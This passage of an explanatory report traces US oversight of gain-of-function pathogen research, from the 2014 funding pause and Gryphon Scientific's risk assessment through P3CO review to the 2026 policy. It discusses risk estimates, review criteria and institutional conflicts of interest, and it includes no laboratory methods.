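The exemption rate of almost half may mean that officials granted exemptions sensibly, or that the original definition covered a good deal of research they did not really want to stop. The MERS cases at least partly support the second explanation.

### What Gryphon Scientific measured

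NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. The assessment, prepared for NSABB, took eight months and ran to about 1,100 pages. Casagrande (2016), the study's principal investigator, presented the main results to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*.

Gryphon treated a laboratory accident as a chain with three links:

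1. An infection occurs outside containment, usually because a worker has caught the virus.
2. The resulting outbreak escapes local control.
3. The virus spreads around the world and causes some number of illnesses and deaths.

The risk is the probability of the first link multiplied by the probability of the second and the size of the third. For the first link, Gryphon drew fault trees, diagrams of how equipment failures and human errors can combine to let a virus out. It interviewed laboratory staff about how often they did each procedure, and ran the model many times with different values to see how much the result changed. For the second link, it used a branching model, in which each infected person passes the virus to a varying number of others. In this model, most chains of infection ended early. Even with the most contagious flu viruses, only a small minority of accidents led to a local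 outbreak, and only a minority of those outbreaks became pandemics.

A modified flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of those infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of properties would pose less risk than the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. For bird flu, only greater transmissibility raised the risk, because natural strains spread too poorly among people to cause a pandemic.

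Gryphon also considered deliberate acts. Laboratories monitor their workers' health and can isolate them, so a person covertly infected outside the laboratory is much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected worker. Such a covert infection would therefore need to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the risk from accidents. Casagrande concluded that security deserved as much attention as safety.

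The danger of published information had dominated the H5N1 dispute. Gryphon found that little additional risk of this kind remained for influenza, because scientists had already published the relevant methods. It counted only risks that a future publication could add, so its finding did not mean that the information was harmless.

The benefits were clearest for work that few people objected to. Making flu strains grow better helps manufacturers produce seasonal vaccine, and adapting coronaviruses to animals lets researchers test treatments. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) lists both growing weakened vaccine strains and adapting human viruses to animals among the studies without significant risks. The benefit claimed for the H5N1 experiments was better surveillance and preparedness. The board's working group called this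 benefit controversial and thought it would need other scientific advances to be fully realised. The research with the most worrying risks therefore had some of the most disputed benefits, which supports a narrow restriction better than the broad one the government had imposed.

### What Gryphon could not measure

Gryphon's figures for accidents were mostly relative. It could estimate how much more dangerous an accident would be with a modified virus than with a natural one, but not how often accidents happen, because there are almost no good records of human error in biological laboratories.

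NSABB's working group, which praised the study overall, explained why readers need to know the starting risk. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may be unimportant, while a twofold increase in a large one may be serious. A twofold difference was also probably within the study's margin of error.

Relative figures also depend on the chosen comparison. Gryphon compared modified pandemic flu viruses with the 1918 strain, which is so dangerous that hardly any change could make it much worse. The same experiments might have looked considerably riskier if Gryphon had used a milder strain.

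Casagrande told the board that nobody can convert greater spread between ferrets into a rate of spread in a human city. Gryphon modelled what would follow if a deliberate attack infected one or ten people, but had no way to estimate how likely such an attack was.

The largest gap was in the analysis of benefits. Gryphon described the benefits in detail but did not estimate how likely any of them were or how many lives they might save. NSABB's working group accepted that this might be the best anyone could do. It also admitted that the risks and benefits of a proposed project therefore could not be compared directly, although enabling such comparisons was a large part of the pause's purpose.

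### The dispute over expected deaths

Other scientists did publish absolute estimates, which varied widely. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, used the infection record of US high-containment laboratories to estimate about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. (Ten laboratories working for ten years at that rate would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one infection, hence Lipsitch and Galvani's figure of nearly 20 per cent.) They put the chance that an infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread globally at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Using a range of possible death tolls, they estimated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

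Fouchier replied in 2015 that research like his would cause a pandemic far less often than once in 33 billion years.

A calculation by Klotz (2015), another critic of the research, helps show how such a gap can arise. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz multiplied out Gryphon's own figures for a bird flu virus that spreads through the air between mammals.

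Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three might have gone unreported. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.15 per cent per laboratory per year. Klotz assumed that scientists would handle the modified virus as carefully as SARS. Gryphon estimated that the chance of infection with SARS was 0.03 times that for seasonal flu, which reduces the rate to 0.0045 per cent.

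Gryphon estimated that about 2 per cent of laboratory infections with seasonal flu would cause a local outbreak, and that about 20 per cent of those outbreaks would become pandemics, so each infection has about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. Multiplying this by the 0.0045 per cent chance of an infection at one laboratory in one year gives a 1.8 in 10 million chance that the laboratory starts a pandemic that year.

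Klotz assumed that a quarter of the world's 7.3 billion people would catch the virus and 5 per cent of them would die, or about 91 million people. Multiplying that by 1.8 in 10 million gives 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Klotz thought this was too low because an infected researcher could start a pandemic directly. He argued that the 2 per cent step was therefore unnecessary and the true figure was about 50 times higher. The table shows the effect of removing that step, and then of replacing the infection rate with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, with the virus and death toll the same in every row.

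| Assumptions | Chance of infection per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection causes a pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klotz, with Gryphon's figures | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 16.4 |
| Klotz, without the local-outbreak step | 0.0045% | 20% | about 820 |
| The same, with Lipsitch and Inglesby's infection rate | 0.2% | 20% | about 36,500 |

Two changes of about fiftyfold each raise the estimate more than two thousandfold, into Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. One pandemic every 33 billion years, with the same death toll, would mean about 0.003 expected deaths a year. The experts disagreed mainly about how often workers become infected and how often an infected worker starts an epidemic, rather than about how bad a pandemic would be.

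On the first question, Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on the average record of many laboratories. Fouchier objected that the infections in that record came from bacteria and a fungus, not viruses, and that his laboratory was much safer than average. It had special containment equipment, vaccinated staff, and antiviral drugs and isolation ready for anyone exposed. These are reasonable grounds for a lower figure, but not for one as low as his. Multiplying the protection from each safeguard assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but they often do not. For example, a worker who fails to notice an exposure will not report it, take the drugs or go into isolation.

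Gryphon's own evidence does not settle the matter. Even if the reporting was complete, finding no infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate as high as 0.15 per cent. Klotz doubted that it was complete, because a researcher who catches seasonal flu will probably assume they caught it outside work. He also complained that Gryphon's chapter on accidents, which contained its main calculation of accident risk, left out the 2014 CDC accidents that had prompted the pause.

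The answer to the second question depends largely on what happens after a worker is infected. Klotz's correction is right if the worker goes home and mixes with other people as usual, but too pessimistic if the laboratory notices the infection quickly and isolates the worker, as Gryphon expected laboratories to do in at least some cases.

Klotz said that no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with 16.4 expected deaths a year. The comparison is a little misleading because the figure is an average of very different outcomes. By his numbers, a laboratory would almost certainly kill nobody in a given year, but would cause 91 million deaths about once in 5.6 million years of work.

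Whether that is tolerable depends on the benefits. Natural flu kills up to 500,000 people a year. To save as many lives as it puts at risk, a laboratory on the first row would have to prevent about 0.003 per cent of those deaths every year, and one on the last row about 7 per cent. The first seems achievable for a good research programme, but the second would be an extraordinary success even for the whole field.

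### From the assessment to NSABB's recommendations

NSABB had no usable sum of risks and benefits, so it needed another way to decide. It drew partly on an ethics paper that NIH commissioned from Michael Selgelid of Monash University. Selgelid proposed placing each study on a spectrum from most to least acceptable, based on considerations such as how important the question is, whether the benefits are proportionate to the risks and how well scientists can manage the dangers. According to Discover, he expected most projects to fall in the middle, where decisions would be difficult. His framework could help reviewers ask the right questions, but it did not give them a threshold for deciding which studies were acceptable.

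The working group also compared several decision rules. One is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The group thought this would make science policy extremely cautious, since almost any technology could conceivably end badly. Another is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Klotz's calculation does this for deaths alone. This method requires probabilities that nobody could supply with confidence. The group settled on a mixture, in which research above a stated threshold of danger would get extra review and the government would revise the rules as it learned more.

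The National Academies held two public meetings during the pause. At the first, in December 2014, participants discussed how to design the assessment, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research*. The second, in March 2016, dealt with the draft recommendations. As a direct result, the working group added a call for an outside advisory body, open to the public, to examine how the oversight policy was working.

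The board adopted the recommendations unanimously on 24 May 2016, with a few minor edits, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The recommendations introduced the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for research that scientists could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen that would probably both spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death in many of them.

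The pause had covered increases in either pathogenicity or transmissibility in any mammal. The board's new definition was much narrower, requiring high levels of both in humans. Requiring both matched Gryphon's finding that the combination posed the greatest danger, though that finding depended partly on the choice of the 1918 virus as the benchmark.

Proposals that met the definition would go through an additional federal review before funding, guided by eight principles. Several set concrete tests, requiring that the expected pathogen be one that could arise naturally, that no safer method be equally effective, and that the institution show it could respond to accidents. Others left most of the judgement to the reviewers, such as the requirements that the potential benefits justify the risks and that the research be "ethically justifiable". The board accepted that some studies should never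 go ahead, but did not list any.

It also recommended that the government find ways to oversee such research regardless of who funded it, and consider collecting data on laboratory accidents. The second proposal was modest, but it addressed the lack of accident data that had made the dispute over expected deaths impossible to resolve.

### How well the pause served its purpose

The pause ended as the government had said it would, when a federal policy replaced it on 19 December 2017. This policy, the P3CO framework, set out how to review proposals before funding them. Wolinetz stressed the extent of the consultation behind it, including six public NSABB meetings, the assessment, the ethics paper and the Academies' two meetings. Opponents of the research got a full hearing, as did the smaller number of scientists who saw no need for extra oversight. The board ended up defining the research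 of concern more clearly than the 2012 policy on dual-use research had.

The pause lasted 38 months, although the government had planned for less than 12. Gryphon's study accounts for only eight of them. NSABB took 19 months to reach its recommendations, and the government then took almost 19 more to turn them into a working policy, though it had allowed three. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the health department's framework followed eleven months later. The announcement had specified what would end the pause but not what would happen if the policy was late, so the delay hurt the scientists waiting for money rather than the officials writing the rules.

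Collins described the new policy as "just a way of regularizing the process", since NIH had been assessing and funding some of this research through exemptions all along. If so, the government might have introduced a formal review much sooner. Inglesby, by contrast, told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see the framework working before the moratorium ended.

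The pause was binding only on federally funded research, but NIH funded most of the relevant American work and some abroad. Fouchier, in the Netherlands, had proposals on hold until the pause ended. A private funder could ignore the government's request to stop. Epstein explains that extending such rules to privately funded research would take new regulations or legislation, which the government could not have produced quickly in October 2014.

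A committee within NIH also had to decide whether the pause covered projects whose status was unclear, so the agency was interpreting a restriction on its own grants. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, argues in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that the committee was too lenient in 2016, when it cleared proposed hybrid coronavirus experiments that NIH grant managers had flagged. Whatever the merits of that decision, an outside reviewer could have made it more convincingly.

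Other scientists found the pause too strict. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that NIH held up one of his grants for months although the flu strain was low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his lab work on seasonal flu, and suspected that reviewers had misunderstood the work. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told NSABB in May 2016 that many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the moratorium applied to them. He suggested giving scientists a contact who could tell them that their work was not of concern. The government had told them in 2014 to ask their funding agency, so either the advice had not reached them or the answers had not been clear enough.

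It is hard to say how much useful research was lost. Shea had warned that scientists might leave the field or move their work to countries with fewer restrictions. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, reduced her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory in 2015, but she blamed a general climate of suspicion after the accidents as much as the pause. When the pause was lifted in December 2017, the projects still on hold could not restart at once. Their leaders first had to submit new or updated proposals, and some of the research was already out of date.

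## P3CO review of pathogen research, 2017 to 2024

In December 2017, the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) review replaced the funding pause. Under P3CO, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, reviewed certain proposals before funding them. White House guidance had left each department to set up its own review, and Epstein explains that the pause would end for each department once it had done so.

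HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen is one that results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. A virus recovered from nature therefore does not count as enhanced, regardless of how dangerous it is.

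### From application to funding decision

Suppose a university laboratory applies to NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, to study how a bird flu virus might become more contagious in people. Peer reviewers first judge the science. If NIAID is then considering the proposal for funding, a programme officer checks whether it might fall under P3CO and passes possible cases to a committee within the institute. The committee asks whether the research is "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the applicants can go through the department's review, change or drop the experiments that triggered it, or submit a new proposal, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

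If the applicants choose the review, NIAID refers the proposal to a group that HHS convenes, whose members should cover fields such as biosafety, vaccine development, law and ethics. The group applies eight criteria:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
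4. No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researchers and their institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
6. The researchers can be expected to communicate the results responsibly, within the law and the terms of the grant.
7. The type of funding lets federal officials and the institution manage the risks throughout the project.
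8. The research is ethically justifiable, in light of values such as avoiding harm, justice and scientific freedom.

P3CO review requires that the pathogen be a credible source of a pandemic. Epstein explains that this kind of rule, which may seem perverse, stops scientists from building a pandemic pathogen that would otherwise probably never have existed.

The group can recommend for or against funding, or recommend funding on condition that the researchers change certain experiments or add safety measures. If a proposal fails any of the criteria, the group should recommend against funding it. But the group's advice does not bind NIAID, which makes the final decision. HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had determined, during work on the White House guidance, that only the agency awarding a grant could decide whether to award it and on what terms. In practice, NIAID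 seems to have followed the group's advice. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) examined two projects that went ahead after review, and found that NIAID had attached conditions consistent with that advice.

The third criterion is hard to apply because it requires reviewers to compare risks and benefits directly, which Gryphon's study had not made possible.

The test for safer methods also has a weakness in its wording. The test is whether another method could answer the same question, and if the question is narrow enough, only one method may be able to answer it. NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*, which the board discussed in 2022, proposed asking whether there was a safer way to obtain the benefits the researchers wanted. A team that proposed making a flu virus more contagious to improve surveillance would then have to explain why it could not improve surveillance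 another way.

### What the trigger left out

The group could review only what a funding agency sent it, so much depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS never defined. One expert told GAO that some people could take it to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. On either reading, an experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing a pandemic virus would escape review, even though most people outside the laboratory would think that chance worth discussing.

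HHS and CDC officials accepted that the phrase was open to interpretation, but NIH officials thought the criteria were well defined. However, NIAID had written its own guidance for staff on when to refer a proposal, which suggests that the criteria were not clear enough. The guidance did tell staff to err on the side of inclusion.

The two-part definition also left out viruses that spread very easily but kill only a small share of the people they infect, even though such a virus can kill millions. NSABB's 2022 draft called for a definition that treated the threat as the product of transmissibility and lethality, so that more of one could make up for less of the other.

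The P3CO framework excluded surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing viruses, and work to develop or produce vaccines. A laboratory that made a flu strain grow faster for a vaccine manufacturer did not need review, which was reasonable for such routine work. But NSABB warned that people could read the exclusions as a blanket exemption for anything connected with vaccines or surveillance. It thought reviewers should consider what pathogen an experiment might produce, whatever the experiment's purpose.

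### The four projects that reached the group

By September 2022, HHS's group had reviewed three proposals, all influenza projects from NIAID. Two had begun in 2013 and had been subject to the pause. The group reviewed them in 2018, and NIAID allowed them to continue. The group found the third acceptable with extra safety measures, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

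By July 2025 the total had risen to four, according to GAO's 2026 report. The policy written in 2024 to replace P3CO was not due to take effect until May 2025. Researchers had modified or removed parts of three projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. Together the two GAO reports imply that only two projects involving enhanced pathogens went ahead after review, and both had finished by January 2023. For two of the four projects, the group concluded that no safer method could address the same research question, which is not very surprising given how the criterion was worded.

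The small number of projects that reached the review group is hard to interpret. The pause had affected 21 projects, but under a much broader definition. NIH told GAO that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the dual-use list, though most of these presumably had nothing to do with making a pandemic virus. Perhaps very little research met the P3CO definition. Researchers may have redesigned their projects to avoid the review, which would be a success if the new designs were safer and nearly as informative. Funders may also have missed cases. HHS's public list covers only the projects that reached the group, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

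### EcoHealth Alliance and Boston University

The two best-known disputes about P3CO concern research that never reached the group.

An NIH grant funded EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research organisation, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. An NIH committee had cleared the grant's hybrid-virus experiments during the pause, and NIH officials told GAO that the grant also fell outside P3CO. Nobody had shown that the bat viruses infected humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also did not anticipate that the experiments would make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

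Yet NIH had seen some risk. When EcoHealth reported in the grant's second year that it had made hybrid viruses, NIH required the work to stop if a hybrid grew better than its parent virus by more than a set amount. Officials said they chose growth as a warning sign because there was little data on how virulent or transmissible these new viruses were.

NIH's position is defensible under the framework's wording, but that wording has a serious problem. The less scientists know about a virus, the harder it is to say that anyone could reasonably anticipate a dangerous result. A lack of evidence becomes a reason to skip the review, when it should probably be a reason to hold one. There was also some evidence by then, since GAO's 2026 report describes a 2013 study in which researchers isolated a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells. Infecting cells in a laboratory is not the same as infecting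 people, but a reviewer would want to know about it.

Without a P3CO review, safety depended on the terms of the grant and on EcoHealth's supervision of its partners. NIH later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored the organisations it passed money to, and moved to end that part of the award.

The case became notorious because of COVID-19. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, a prominent critic of the research, wrote in NSABB's *Written Public Comments* (2022) that lapses in oversight "may have caused the current pandemic". None of the literature that GAO reviewed for its 2026 report identified an outbreak that had definitively come from gain-of-function research of concern, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of none either. The eighth thought the research had caused the pandemic "beyond a reasonable doubt". Whether NIH should have referred the proposal depends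 on what officials knew when they funded it, not on whether the research caused the pandemic.

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted the results of an experiment that combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to study the severity of the Omicron variant. P3CO applied only to proposals for HHS funding. The university said it had done the experiment without federal funds, though federal money had helped develop the tools, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2023) in the *New York Times*.

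Whoever funds their work, laboratories must register with the government and accept inspections if they hold "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as especially hazardous. SARS-CoV-2 was not on the list. CDC officials told GAO that adding it would have burdened the hospitals and laboratories responding to the pandemic, and that the law let them waive the requirements for at most 60 days. CDC had listed hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus in November 2021, but Boston University's hybrid contained no material from the original SARS virus. The separate policies on dual-use research covered only 15 agents, all of them select agents, so they did not apply either.

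Even the 2021 listing depended partly on luck. CDC officials said it followed a call from an institution planning research that could have enhanced SARS-CoV-2. No rule required the call, and a less scrupulous institution might not have made it.

White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens was privately funded and therefore outside P3CO. They said P3CO covered only federally funded research because the officials who developed the guidance had understood that the government paid for most of this work. That may have been true, but GAO pointed out that HHS might not know of a privately funded laboratory unless the laboratory had registered to hold select agents.

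### The anonymous reviewers

News reports revealed in January 2019 that HHS had approved new experiments under the framework. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* points out that the department had by then neither notified the public nor described its process. NIH director Francis Collins responded in a statement that March (NIH, 2019). He confirmed that the review group had found two proposals acceptable, and defended keeping reviews private so that reviewers could criticise proposals candidly. NIH did publish information about projects once it had funded them.

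GAO said it could not assess whether the reviewers had enough technical expertise, because HHS did not publish their qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. HHS officials replied that some staff had faced threats because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. The officials also did not want to reveal intellectual property in proposals that had not yet been funded.

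The threats are a good reason to withhold names, but a much weaker reason to withhold qualifications. NIH publishes the selection criteria for its ordinary grant reviewers, and HHS could have described the expertise in the P3CO group without identifying anyone. It could also have explained in general terms how the group weighed risks against benefits. NSABB's 2022 draft judged that the group appeared to have the right expertise, so HHS may have been hiding a perfectly competent process. GAO asked HHS to share this kind of information in 2023, and HHS had not done so to GAO's satisfaction by December 2025. (The US government's framework for testing AI models is also unpublished.)

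In a 2022 *Science* article, Pannu and colleagues further objected that all the reviewers were government officials, so the department that funded the research was also judging its risks. According to CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, the article called for an independent assessment led by the government, with experts from outside it. It also recommended that every federal agency funding this kind of research submit it for review, and that the policy on dual-use research cover all human pathogens.

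### The plan to widen the review and the virologists' reply

On 27 January 2023, NSABB unanimously approved a draft report that went further (NSABB, 2023). The board proposed reviewing work that could reasonably be expected to make any pathogen at least moderately transmissible or moderately virulent, if the result was also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted to end the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, and to oversee research regardless of who funded it. Kenneth Bernard, a member, said that the existing system offered "a lot of oversight on paper". Gerald Parker, the board's chairman, admitted that covering private research would be hard because it would probably require legislation.

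The proposal alarmed many virologists. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a 2023 commentary, calls it "a massive increase in the scope of federal oversight of microbiology". It warns that many unnecessary reviews will obstruct important research unless the government clearly defines which experiments need review. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist at the University of Saskatchewan, asked Zimmer and Mueller who would decide what was "reasonable" and "anticipated", and whether the policy would affect a few more studies or nearly all of virology. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, doubted that the government had the technical capacity for so many reviews.

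The virologists were especially worried about losing the exclusions. In the same commentary, they ask whether scientists could have tracked SARS-CoV-2 and developed vaccines so quickly in 2020 under this oversight. NSABB had proposed urgent reviews for work that was critical in a public health emergency, but the virologists object that even an expedited review takes time. Surveillance is of little use if it comes after the virus has spread. Manufacturers also update flu vaccines every year, usually without an emergency that would qualify the work for urgent review. These objections seem a strong argument for keeping a narrow exclusion for routine vaccine and surveillance work and listing what it covers, but they are less convincing as a defence of the broad exclusions in the 2017 framework.

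In its 2022 draft, NSABB said that uncertainty about the review process could discourage scientists from important projects, or from specialising in certain pathogens at all. HHS had given funding agencies no directive on how to carry out the framework, and researchers had no guidance on what the review required or how long it would take. This deterrent effect is plausible, but there is no count of the projects abandoned. With only four referrals in more than seven years, the review itself cannot have held up many grants, so any wider damage must have come from researchers avoiding it.

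Despite their public argument, virologists and their critics agreed that the rule for deciding which projects needed review was too vague. A vague rule lets a funder who wants to support a risky project decide that it falls outside the review, and it leads cautious scientists to drop harmless projects. GAO's main recommendation, a documented standard for "reasonably anticipated", would have helped with both problems. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation, and had still not implemented it at the end of 2025.

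### Who decides that a proposal is dangerous enough

Somebody would still have to apply a better definition, and under P3CO that was usually the institute that wanted to fund the research. By the time NIAID's committee considered a referral, peer reviewers had already judged the science to be good and the institute was considering funding it. Referring the proposal meant delay, extra work and the possibility that another group would advise against it. Not referring it would have no consequences for NIAID unless there was an accident or an outcry.

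GAO did not fault the framework on independence. It noted that funding agencies used internal committees to decide on referrals, and that the White House guidance suggested placing oversight in offices that do not report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. These arrangements offer some protection against a programme officer's bias towards a project, but little against the shared interests of an institute whose purpose is to support research on infectious disease. For research in NIH's own laboratories, the policy did not require the internal committee to look for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022, almost five years after the framework began.

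Giving scientists and universities more of the decision creates similar difficulties. NSABB wanted them to take more responsibility for spotting dangerous research because they know it best. EBRC (2023), a consortium of engineering biologists, saw advantages in this, including faster reviews and researchers who thought harder about safety. But it warned that institutions might shut down whole areas of research they lacked the capacity to review, or set the threshold for review too high and miss the chance to add safeguards. A university that wants to avoid the burden of review can refuse the work or decide that it is not dangerous.

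The people most exposed to a pandemic had no part in the decision. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) observed that the public had not consented to the risk and in most cases did not know about it, and that people in other countries had a legitimate interest too. Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, argued that many people from outside virology and outside the United States should shape the rules. They told virologists that this would be in their discipline's interest. They may well be right, since rules virologists wrote for themselves would be unlikely to survive the next scandal.

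One remedy is to give the decision to a body that neither funds nor conducts the research. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Zimmer and Mueller that the White House should create an independent agency for this. Parker and Epstein later helped to write *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which makes a similar proposal. An independent agency would have less to lose by calling a project dangerous. It might be too cautious, however, because the public would blame it for an outbreak but would rarely notice a treatment that nobody had developed.

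Making the agency independent would also achieve little if it still had to wait for funders to refer cases. It would need the power to examine at least a random sample of unreferred proposals. If it found few that should have been referred, the small number of P3CO cases would be reassuring. HHS could also have made referral less burdensome by promising a decision within a fixed time, as NSABB's call for standard review timelines implied. A scientist or programme officer is more likely to admit that a project might be dangerous if doing so would delay it by six weeks than if it might delay it by a year.

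An AI company that tests its own model has a stronger conflict of interest than NIAID had, because the company decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and may lose revenue if it has.

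## The US policy that replaced P3CO

The Biden administration issued a replacement for P3CO in May 2024. The policy covered both dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens, and was due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function".

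NIH carried out the suspension through a notice in June 2025. The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* (2025) quotes its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more pathogenic or more transmissible. The 2014 pause had also covered increases in either property, but only in influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, while the new suspension was not limited to a list of viruses.

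OSTP missed its early September 2025 deadline. It approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026).

### Seven outcomes and a test of harm

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines with a two-part test. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

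1. Making a biological agent more harmful. This includes creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules.
2. Disrupting useful immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine.
3. Making the agent resist treatment or prevention, or helping it evade detection.
4. Making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. Changing which hosts or tissues it infects.
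6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
7. Creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system no longer works properly, and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

The policy relies mainly on the second part of the definition, which limits dangerous research to work that could do serious damage to society. Adapting a human virus to mice changes which hosts it infects, and the 2014 pause applied to MERS researchers who were doing this to test treatments. Under the new policy, that change alone doesn't make the work dangerous. The second part also closes a gap in P3CO, because a virus that spreads very easily but kills few of the people it infects could now count.

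Research that could produce one of the seven outcomes, and serious harm, is classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies can fund it only after an independent body has reviewed it and made a recommendation. P3CO reviewers could approve the creation of an enhanced pathogen if they thought the benefits justified the risks. Under the new policy, reviewers must instead check that a project does not fall into the banned category, and researchers must explain how they will modify their experiments to keep it out. Reviewers still consider benefits to some extent, because a footnote directs them to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. They therefore still have to compare risks and benefits, which Gryphon could not do in its study, but the comparison is now part of deciding whether research counts as dangerous.

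Unlike P3CO, the policy explains how likely an outcome must be to trigger a review. Relevant experts must expect it to occur with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one-in-five chance of producing a pandemic virus would clearly need review. It is less clear whether the government would ban it, because the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that makes research dangerous rather than potentially dangerous.

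### From a list of agents to a judgement of risk

The 2012 policy on dual-use research applied to projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of seven listed effects. The 2026 policy lists seven outcomes similar to those effects, but it replaces the list of agents with the test of societal harm. Almost any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can cause disease now counts as a biological agent.

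A list is easy to apply, because scientists can readily agree on whether an organism is on it, but it goes out of date. SARS-CoV-2 was not on the dual-use list when researchers at Boston University combined two of its strains, and a newly discovered virus will not be on any list. Reviewers who judge consequences can deal with such cases, but they may disagree widely about whether an experiment could harm society.

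Cobb describes the change as a move away from frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens. The dual-use policies did use such lists, but P3CO already relied on officials' judgement, and those officials referred very few projects for review. Replacing a list with a judgement of risk therefore does not guarantee more reviews.

### Attestations, reviewers and penalties

Before applying for federal money, the scientist leading a project must decide whether it is dangerous or potentially dangerous and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might fall into either category, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

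The agency passes these documents to a single government-wide review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can request an expedited review of at most 30 days for work that responds to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. These deadlines partly meet NSABB's call for standard timelines, but the 90 days begin only when the review body receives the documents, and the policy sets no time limit for the institutional committee.

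The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. This is a large change from P3CO, whose reviewers were anonymous. Some good candidates may refuse to serve, given the threats that HHS staff reported. The official name, "independent third-party review body", also suggests more independence than the policy guarantees. Funding agencies set up the body, government officials can sit on it, and it only advises the agency that wants to fund the project.

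The review body's most useful new power is to audit projects that nobody has referred to it. Each year it may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. NIH's infectious-disease institute issued about 1,000 grants in fiscal year 2013, so a quarter of a similar number would be about 250 projects. If a random sample of that size contained no missed cases, the reviewers could be about 95 per cent confident that the true share of missed cases was below 1.2 per cent. Nobody could make a comparable estimate for P3CO. However, the policy does not require the body to carry out any audits.

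Agencies can withdraw funding from anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from federal life-science money for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. Institutions must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to liability under the False Claims Act.

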